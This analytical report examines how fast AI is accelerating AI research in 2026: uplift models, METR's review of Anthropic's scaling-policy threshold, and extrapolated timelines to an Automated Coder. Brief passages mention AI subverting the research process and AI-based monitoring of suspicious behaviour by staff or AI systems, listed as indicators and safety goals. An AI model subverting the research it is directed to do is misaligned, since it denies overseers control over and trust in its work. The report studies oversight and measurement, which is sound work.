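Some of the new code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic saved four years of labour only if it would otherwise have assigned someone to make them.

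Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, used a standard economic model to convert the eightfold rise into uplift:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and AI helps only with coding, eight times as much code multiplies research output by the square root of eight, or about 2.83.

This formula makes an assumption about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and planning. Kwa tried other assumptions and got nearly the same answer. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers move their time to other work, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI makes each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. The time this frees raises overall uplift to 2.75x. If extra code is a very good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their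 time coding, so each hour needs to be only 4.2 times as productive, and uplift is 3.07x. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up routine code more than important code, his estimates fell to between 2.33x and 2.66x.

The answer depends much more on β, the share of time spent on coding. Kwa says he is very unsure of this share but keeps it at one half throughout. The basic formula gives 1.9x if the share is 30% and 4.3x if it is 70%.

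AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate to about 2x. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, and code per person still rose to eight times the old level by spring 2026.

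Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is 2.5x, but his colleague Nate Rush thinks Kwa relies too much on one metric. Rush suggests that AI code could be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it could have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code as before. The basic formula then gives an uplift of 1.6x, close to Greenblatt's guess. Anthropic could narrow this disagreement by having reviewers judge a random sample of its old and new merged code.

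Counting code changes instead of lines would not remove the problem. Programmers ordered to double the number of changes they submit could split the same work into smaller pieces.

A software release also requires people to decide what to build, review the code and test it, so the number of releases may grow much more slowly than the amount of code. Anthropic, for example, reports that human review began to hold up its engineers as they merged more code.

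### Counting discoveries

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the pace of discovery in public records up to August 2026. The clearest change was in security flaws. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly, though exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure.

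METR judged an acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to measure. Authors posted 743 new combinatorics papers in July, up from 377 in January. But *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026), a study of academic preprints, found no increase in the number of theorems, figures or tables per paper. METR also found that AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists between January and mid-August 2026, and called this weak evidence of acceleration.

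The records closest to AI research showed no clear acceleration. These were seven measures of algorithmic efficiency that METR tracked, including the speed of training small models and the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, AI made five of the record-setting contributions, but these account for a fairly small share of the total improvement.

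METR found this puzzling because AI companies have announced such gains in their own systems. Companies may keep most of their discoveries secret. Anthropic also limits how much Fable 5 helps the public develop frontier models, so outsiders may have a weaker tool than Anthropic's staff. The public record therefore shows that public efficiency research had not sped up dramatically by August, but it doesn't show what was happening inside the companies.

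### Why the numbers differ

Most of these discrepancies can arise within a single working week. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, half of them on coding, and AI makes coding four times as fast but doesn't help with anything else. She still codes for 20 hours a week, so she produces four times as much code.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much faster does she finish a coding task? | 4x |
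| How much faster could she do her old week's work? | 1.6x (25 hours instead of 40) |
| How much longer would her new week's work take without AI? | 2.5x (100 hours instead of 40) |
| How much more research does she produce, by Kwa's basic formula? | 2x |
| How much faster does AI improve if all researchers gain as much? | About 1.3x |

All five answers are correct for the same person and the same model. A trial on coding tasks is meant to measure the figure in the top row, although METR's volunteers left out many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. People who answer a survey by imagining their present work without AI give the figure in the third row. Counting code also gives 4x, but this measures how much she produces, and the figure is that high only because she still spends 20 hours coding.

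The last row uses Greenblatt's estimate that research progress grows with labour to the power 0.55 and with compute for experiments to the power 0.45. Doubling effective labour with the same chips therefore makes research about 1.46 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to this research and the rest to larger training runs, which the extra labour does not speed up. AI progress overall is therefore about 1.3 times as fast.

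By the same calculation, Kwa's 2.83x uplift would speed up AI progress by about 1.5x. His claim that uplift exceeds 2x is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress. But Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents. If the exponent for labour is between 0.3 and 0.7, a 4x uplift would speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1.

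Anthropic and Greenblatt also disagree about how much uplift a doubling would take. Anthropic estimated roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would be about 40x if it meant the survey figure. Greenblatt thinks about 5x would be enough. If he is right, a company relying on Anthropic's estimate could pass the threshold long before it expects to.

### What companies could measure instead

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track several indicators together, because no single one measures the automation of AI research closely enough. The table lists the paper's main proposals and what each could add to the evidence above.

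| Indicator | What it could add |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Early signs of what AI could automate |
| Trials comparing people and AI | Measured effects to check against perceptions |
| Staff surveys | Differences between teams, such as safety and capabilities |
| Researchers' use of time | The share of work that is still coding |
| Number of researchers | Whether the company needs fewer people for the same work |
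| Distribution of compute | How much goes to experiments |
| Capital's share of research spending | Whether money is moving from salaries to chips |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI helps choose directions as well as carry them out |
| Lists of what AI may do | How much the company trusts AI to act without approval |
| Reviews of past defects | Errors that faster work let through |
| Incidents of AI subverting the research process | Whether AI works against the people directing it |

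Records of how researchers spend their time would help most with the dispute over Anthropic's code. In Kwa's model, an eightfold rise in code is consistent with researchers spending either 17% or 95% of their time on coding, depending on how well code substitutes for other work. Records from before AI would also replace his guess that researchers then spent half their time coding. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups build software to track researchers' time.

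Companies could fairly easily report the number of researchers, the distribution of compute and capital's share, but these figures are hard to interpret on their own. A company might hire more researchers because AI makes each one more valuable, or buy more chips because it has more customers. Reviews of past defects take the most effort and come too late to prevent the errors they uncover.

Secrecy is another obstacle. Anthropic said it made redactions in METR's October 2026 assessment to remove information that could help competitors. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the sensitive indicators, and possibly publish only industry-wide totals. Totals would protect the companies but could hide a single developer that had moved far ahead.

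*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that the proposal sets no level at which automation becomes excessive. A company could report every indicator and still not know when to stop. This is a serious weakness in a safety rule but matters less in a nowcast, where it is more important that companies all define the indicators the same way and keep those definitions from quarter to quarter.

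## Has a threshold been crossed? METR's assessment of Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic had to make a nowcast of this kind in 2026 because its safety policy contains a threshold for the pace of AI progress. In August the company said publicly that AI had not doubled that pace. In November it told investors that it had met the threshold. Between the two statements, METR finished an eleven-week review of the company's internal data and concluded that the pace had probably doubled, though with wide uncertainty.

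### What the threshold requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, includes a threshold for automated research and development (R&D). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that capabilities improve twice as fast, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. The second could happen while people are still doing much of the research.

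Version 3.0 of the policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which Anthropic acknowledged could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. The current version distinguishes the two. The distinction matters a lot for deciding when the threshold is reached, because the median respondent in Anthropic's staff survey already reported doubled productivity in November 2025.

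To count, a doubled pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI gave such help. It must be plausible that AI, rather than more staff or chips, caused a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also look likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues. The policy applies when Anthropic can "observe or expect" the doubling, so the company does not have to wait until it has measured any of this.

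Crossing Anthropic's threshold has milder consequences than crossing OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, at which OpenAI promises to halt development. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of plans. These goals include recording critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

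### From "less than a factor of 2" to "imminently"

Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models in periodic risk reports. In February 2026 it concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D by Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model. METR reviewed the report and found the argument inadequate. It objected to weaknesses in the staff survey and to Anthropic's counting one missing answer as a negative one. More importantly, it objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate research fully. METR still accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including its own evaluations, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do R&D in key fields.

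The August report did address acceleration. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The company had become less confident of this because models were scoring near the maximum on its most concrete tests.

The private version Anthropic gave METR was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

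METR was right about the wording, because nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 times the old pace from twice the old pace. Over a year, that is the difference between 23.6 and 24 months of progress at the old pace. Anthropic had some reason to stress that it was below the threshold if it thought its estimate was too high, but readers of the public report could not see how close the estimate was.

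In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

Anthropic's own estimates kept rising in the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7x in the documentation for a Haiku model, one of its smaller ones.

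Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks in a prospectus. In the first version, filed on 26 October, it warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The admission shows that access to all the internal data does not guarantee a timely nowcast. According to Zinner, this is partly because staff have already done the research that produced the models by the time benchmark scores reveal a faster trend.

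### What METR examined

METR published its main assessment on the same day as its review of the August report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had a small team at Anthropic, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

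The records covered models that Anthropic had not released, though METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves. METR could place released and unreleased models on one timeline by using the date on which most employees got access to each. Launch dates are less useful for this purpose because a company may use a model internally for months before launching it, and the model can help build its successor during that time.

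METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data and redact non-public information. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety halfway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

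METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared the rise in scores since October 2025 with the rise from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa give the same results:

| Basis of METR's estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
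| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, including private evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The overall judgement concerns "well-specified tasks", the kind with clear instructions and gradable results. Most of the METR team shared it, but not all.

### How firm the doubling is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from METR's choice of models and its assumptions about the tasks, and those assumptions matter more than the scores.

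An index like AECI estimates the distance between two models from the tasks they solve, so the result depends on how task difficulty is distributed. A small gain in ability can raise scores a lot if many tasks are close together in difficulty, but the same rise requires a large gain if they are spread out. METR tried several assumptions about this distribution and got accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the scores alone cannot show which is right. The saturation of Anthropic's benchmarks makes the acceleration even harder to estimate.

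METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers' models are included. The early scores may understate how good Anthropic's older models were, in which case part of the company's apparent acceleration is an artifact of those low scores. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. Only the first explanation weakens the case for a doubling.

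METR's baseline also differs from the policy's. METR used the average pace over 19 months, whereas the policy's baseline is the fastest pace Anthropic sustained without much help from AI. Suppose AECI rose by an average of 15 points a year, but at a rate of 18 points a year in its fastest sustained stretch. A new pace of 29 points a year would then be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the fastest.

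This problem may already have arisen. Anthropic was fairly confident that its speed-up in 2025 came from factors other than AI, and METR also thinks that such factors played a large part late that year. If the faster pace of late 2025 counts as sustained progress without much AI help, the baseline is higher and the threshold is further away, but METR's baseline is about right if that pace was too brief to count. Anthropic's policy is unclear about how long "extended" progress has to last.

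### One jump or a faster trend

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored far above its predecessors. A sceptic could say that Anthropic had made one large jump and was otherwise improving at its old pace. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* gave a reason to expect this, since leaked information suggested that Mythos belonged to a new tier of models larger than the Opus series. If Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of compute for it, later models might return to a slower trend. The post also said that Anthropic might tune its models more heavily to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores compared with Epoch AI's independent ones.

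Scores from unreleased models greatly weakened the simple version of this objection. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, but argues that the internal models rule this out because they kept improving quickly after Mythos.

A mixture of the two remains possible. Commenting on METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that the points also fit a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. For example, if the old pace was 15 points a year and the latest year's gain was 29 points, Anthropic could have moved steadily at 1.9 times the old pace. Or it could have gained 7.5 points in six months at the old pace, jumped by about 9 points, and gained another 12 in the next six months at 1.63 times the old pace.

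Which of these two histories is correct affects whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The present pace is close to double if the trend has been steady. If there was a jump, the company still made almost two years' progress in one, but its present pace is well short of double. In that case, the gain over the next year would be about 24 points instead of 29, unless another jump followed or the pace rose again.

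Dprkay points out that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and infers that each pair is two versions of the same pretrained model. If so, METR has fewer independent observations than there are data points on the chart. The models in each pair differed by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year.

More frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* accounts for this by using a straight line to fill in scores for the days between record-setting models, so that every day counts equally however many models come out. Someone with Anthropic's full data could apply the same method to AECI.

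### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the increase is about 0.7, so without AI progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The policy requires only that AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, and half would probably be enough. AI's exact share matters more for predicting whether the acceleration will continue, because hiring can raise the pace once but does not feed back on itself as better AI does.

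Some of METR's evidence on what caused the speed-up is public. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, which counts against the idea that Mythos was merely the product of a bigger training run. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it was due to AI.

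Staff also described "signs of life" from AI working more independently. But METR found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Recursive self-improvement had therefore not begun under the definition that requires the loop to run without humans.

In METR's account, factors other than AI were important when the pace rose in late 2025, but AI explains most of the higher pace a year later. The causes could have changed in this way if hiring and other improvements gave a temporary boost, and AI became useful enough to replace that boost as it faded. A simpler explanation is that whatever raised the pace in late 2025 was still keeping it high a year later. The AECI trend can't show which explanation is right, because it has a single slope for the whole year.

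### What outsiders cannot check

METR presumably had better evidence for its explanation, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR could say only which kinds of evidence were missing: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. An outsider would need this information to tell whether AI, hiring or a single large model had caused the speed-up, and whether it would last.

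Publishing everything might not have settled the question either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR wanted readers to be much less dependent on its judgement than they are now.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to determine by how much. His argument for the redactions has some force, since a detailed explanation of what made research faster would help competitors. It is weaker for summary figures, such as separate estimates of the speedup for pretraining and reinforcement learning,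 which would reveal much less about the methods.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's pretraining loss curve, after OpenAI had released its own (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Outsiders can now look for a change in the trend without relying on AECI's assumptions about task difficulty. But the curve leaves out what models learn in reinforcement learning, and it does not show how much AI contributed to any improvement.

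### Cotra's inference from progress to labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of progress would imply a far larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. She works back from overall progress to labour in three steps.

The first step separates software from compute. Of the two parts of effective compute, AI speeds up only the gains from better algorithms. If training compute used to supply a share *c* of progress and still grows at the old rate, then the pace of software progress, *s*, has to satisfy

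c + (1 − c) × s = 2

If *c* is a third, *s* is 2.5, and if *c* is a half, *s* is 3. Cotra estimates that *s* is about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. This step assumes that AECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute and that training compute did not grow faster than before. METR's findings support the second assumption.

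In the second step Cotra asks how much extra labour would make software progress two to three times as fast. Her formula resembles Ryan Greenblatt's, but assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

software progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If software progress grows with the square root of labour, then with the same chips, twice the progress takes four times the labour, and three times the progress takes nine times the labour. The square-root assumption is hard to test and has a large effect. If progress depended on labour to the power 0.7, two to three times the progress would take 2.7 to 4.8 times the labour. At a power of 0.3, it would take 10 to 39 times.

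The last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Before AI contributed much, growth in staff and chips was enough to offset this and keep progress steady. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, but the human workforce and chip supply grow no faster than before, so AI must provide more and more uplift to maintain the new pace.

Suppose a company used to double both its research staff and its experiment compute every year, and this kept the pace of software progress constant. If software progress then runs twice as fast, an uplift of 4x is enough at first. After six months, the company has used up a year's worth of ideas but has had only half a year's growth in staff and compute, so it needs an uplift of 8x. If software progress runs three times as fast, the required uplift rises from 9x to 36x over the same six months.

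Cotra estimates about 10x serial labour acceleration, as Redwood Research defined it, though substantially more or less is still plausible. She notes that her estimate is close to the 12x that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to several of METR's estimates, with the assumed share of earlier progress that came from training compute ranging from zero to half. It leaves out the extra labour needed as ideas get harder to find.

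| Overall pace | Software pace needed | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.4x to 1.8x | 2x to 3.2x |
| 1.9x | 1.9x to 2.8x | 3.6x to 7.8x |
| 2x | 2x to 3x | 4x to 9x |
| 2.8x | 2.8x to 4.6x | 7.8x to 21x |

At 1.4x, the figure when all developers' models are included, the required labour uplift is no more than the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in March. The required uplift is extraordinary only if the doubling is real. The table also assumes that all the extra software progress comes from AI, so the required uplift is smaller if new staff contributed some of it.

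The inference also works in reverse. With Greenblatt's exponents, his spring guess of a 1.55x uplift would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, which fits the speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x that, according to Mowshowitz, he had expected for 2026. Cotra's argument gives anyone who finds an uplift near 10x implausible a reason to doubt the doubling, or to doubt that AI caused most of it. If METR's private evidence is reliable, however, either uplift rose very quickly between spring and autumn or labour matters more to progress than Cotra's formula allows.

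Cotra trusts METR's estimate and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also expects the acceleration to compound, which would mean reaching later thresholds much earlier.

### Anthropic's determination and its commercial interest

On 10 November, four days after Cotra published her argument, Anthropic amended its prospectus again to say it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A day earlier, it had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

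These statements are consistent because the policy can apply before any existing model has produced a measured doubling. Anthropic reached the same answer as Cotra, but based it on what it expected to happen next, whereas Cotra relied on the past year's progress.

Anthropic had money at stake. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the company was planning what could be the largest initial public offering ever. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with Anthropic warning that it would lose to rivals if it did not achieve this. Investors who accept that plan would welcome evidence that AI is already speeding up the company's research.

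But Anthropic has not acted as if it simply wanted to exaggerate the acceleration. Its public report in August made the acceleration look smaller than its private figures did, and its chief executive called in September for the industry to slow down. A company can also be sued over misleading claims in a prospectus. METR, which depends on donations, had not expected a substantial acceleration, so its estimate is unlikely to reflect what it hoped to find. However, its data came from Anthropic, and it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Commercial interest is therefore a stronger reason to worry about which evidence Anthropic withholds than to dismiss METR's estimate.

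Anthropic's determination of 10 November is harder to assess than METR's estimate. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Anthropic also redacted evidence from METR's assessment, including forecasts for future models. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic's next models improve as fast as a doubling implies, but they cannot compare the results with what Anthropic expected when it made the determination.

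## Extrapolating a trend to a date

The most direct way to turn a nowcast into a forecast is to assume that a quantity will keep growing at its present rate. If it doubles every D months, then after t months it will be 2^(t/D) times its present size. Setting this equal to the required level and solving for t gives

time left = doubling time × log₂(required level ÷ present level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. A quantity that must grow eightfold needs three doublings, which will take 18 months if each takes six months.

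A forecaster needs three numbers: the current capability level, its doubling time and the threshold level. The first two are nowcasts and the third is usually a guess. The forecaster also has to assume that the doubling time will stay the same.

### Coding uplift in August 2026

The AI Futures Project used this formula to estimate when a leading developer would have an Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates coding uplift, the uplift of a developer's programmers, and assumes that the gain, uplift minus one, grows exponentially.

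Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a gain (the uplift minus 1) that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20x at the threshold. On these inputs, the gain must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the threshold in May 2028.

All three inputs involved judgement. Kokotajlo took the 1.04x from METR's second trial as roughly a lower limit on the present uplift, and the 4x from Anthropic's staff survey as one of several signs that the true figure was higher. The survey results implied a doubling time of about two months. But the authors thought that Mythos Preview, the model behind the 4x, was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend, so they dated it to when a model that good would have appeared on the trend. This lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened it further, to five months, partly out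 of respect for colleagues who thought uplift was growing more slowly. The group's full model gave a median threshold of 32x, which he lowered to 20x because that model leaves out the possibility of using AI for coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Months left | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
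| Present uplift 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
| Required uplift 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

Uncertainty about the present uplift shifts the date by 20 months, while the higher requirement shifts it by less than four. In the formula, halving the present gain and doubling the required gain each add one doubling time, so the difference arises because people disagree much more about the present uplift than about the requirement. Estimates of 1.2x and 4x correspond to gains of 0.2 and 3, a 15-fold difference, while the required gains of 19 and 31 differ by a factor of only 1.6. Even a requirement of 100x would delay the date no more than a present uplift of 1.2x does.

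An error in the doubling time applies to every doubling still to come, so it matters a lot when the threshold is far away but hardly at all when it is near.

Errors in the estimated uplift and its growth rate can also add up. An uplift of 4x with a doubling time of 3.5 months puts the threshold nine months away, while 1.2x with a doubling time of seven months puts it 46 months away. Such combinations are quite likely, because people who trust the staff surveys have reason to accept both the high uplift and the fast growth.

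### The full model

The calculation above is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which simulates the growth of effective compute and predicts that the Automated Coder will arrive when effective compute reaches the required amount. Nobody knows that amount, so the authors estimate it separately from coding uplift, revenue and time horizons. Each author then combines the three estimates using their own weights, and they give uplift the most weight.

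The revenue method starts from the leading developer's annualised revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index was rising by about 15 points a year, so revenue was growing about tenfold a year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) predicts that this will slow, and gives a median of five- to sevenfold a year for the current growth rate. If a company with an Automated Coder would earn 20 times as much as the leading developer does now, revenue would reach that level in about 16 months at tenfold annual growth and 22 months at fivefold. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it can also rise because a company uses more of its chips to serve customers or raises its prices.

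The authors also corrected their assumption that progress was still running at the speed people would achieve without AI. As AI began to help, this assumption made the model underestimate how much effective compute each recent gain in capability had required, so its predicted date for the Automated Coder would have been too early.

After seeing the model's results, each author gave an overall forecast for the Automated Coder:

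| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't apply if governments or companies slow it down. Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the simple formula's date of May 2028, partly because in the full model the gain doubles faster as AI takes over more of the coding.

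Halstead and Lifland both allowed for errors in the model. With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and he lowered this to 60%. Lifland chose a later date than the model gave him, partly because he had done the same with the group's previous model and thought the later date had been closer.

### Where the threshold lies on a scale of time horizons

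The first version of the AI Futures Model relied on METR's time horizons, which are much better measured than uplift. But it is hard to know what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. According to the AI Futures Model, it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. A company whose AI completes half of all month-long tasks still needs engineers for the other half, and for work that does not come in separate tasks.

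The table starts from the one-week (40-hour) horizon that the best public models had reached by November 2026. It shows how many more months it would take to meet each of three possible requirements if the horizon kept doubling at the recent pace, or if it doubled every seven months, as METR originally estimated.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
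| One working month (167 hours) | 7 | 14 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 20 | 40 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 32 | 63 |

At the faster rate, the choice of requirement changes the date by about two years. Forecasters who use time horizons can therefore estimate the current level fairly well but are very uncertain about the threshold, and the reverse is true for those who use uplift.

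The forecast date also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are around 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's suite. It estimates that horizons on tasks picked at random from AI companies' work are shorter than on METR's suite by a factor of two or three. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or nearly 16 months at the recent rate. Forecasters who expect full automation when AI can do "month-long tasks" therefore have to specify what kind of tasks they mean.

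An early 2026 forecast shows how a good extrapolation can still give an inaccurate date. *METR Time Horizons* calculated that, if the pace held, models would have horizons of about six months in early 2028. It said this would probably be enough to speed up AI companies' research and development about twofold. The trend has held so far. A one-week horizon in November 2026 that doubles every 3.5 months would reach six months in about March 2028. But METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had already roughly doubled in speed by October 2026, when the best public models had horizons of only about one twenty-fifth of six months.

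Some of this discrepancy may not be real. Anthropic's internal models were probably ahead of the public ones, METR's estimate is uncertain, and AI may not have caused all of the speed-up. But even if the internal models had horizons three times as long, the guess about the threshold would still be off by a factor of eight, which is three doublings, or nearly a year.

### Different curves through the same points

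The doubling time has been changing. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Using an enlarged task suite, METR later estimated about three months for models released in 2025 and four months for those released in 2024 and 2025 together. If the threshold requires a time horizon of one working year, the difference between three and four months alone moves the date by nearly six months.

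One interpretation is that a change in training methods moved AI from one steady pace to a faster one. Another is that each doubling takes less time than the last, which is growth faster than exponential. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, horizons would reach a working year in 16 months, compared with 20 if every doubling took 3.6 months. They would reach ten working years in 22 months instead of 32, and become infinite after 36. An infinite horizon would mean only that AI succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length, but a forecaster who assumed a steady doubling time would never predict it.

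To find out which kind of curve fits best, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability, using data up to early 2026. The slowest-growing was a straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. (For METR's time horizons, Epoch used the logarithm, so a straight line there means steady doubling.) Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions against later data, then added one more observation and repeated the test. It mainly compared the errors in predictions up to six months ahead.

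On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and one for all others. Progress was two to three times as fast among reasoning models. But several faster-than-linear curves also fit well, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It came from a programming benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

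Forecast errors over six months are a poor guide to what happens after two years. In the example above, the faster-than-exponential curve gives a horizon only about 5% longer than the exponential curve does after six months, a difference far too small for METR to detect. After two years, it gives a horizon 14 times as long as the exponential curve does.

Progress could also slow down. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that doubling times would return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' compute. The slowdown had not happened by November 2026, but the forecast runs through 2027.

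### The update of November 2026

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier. This time they focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher.

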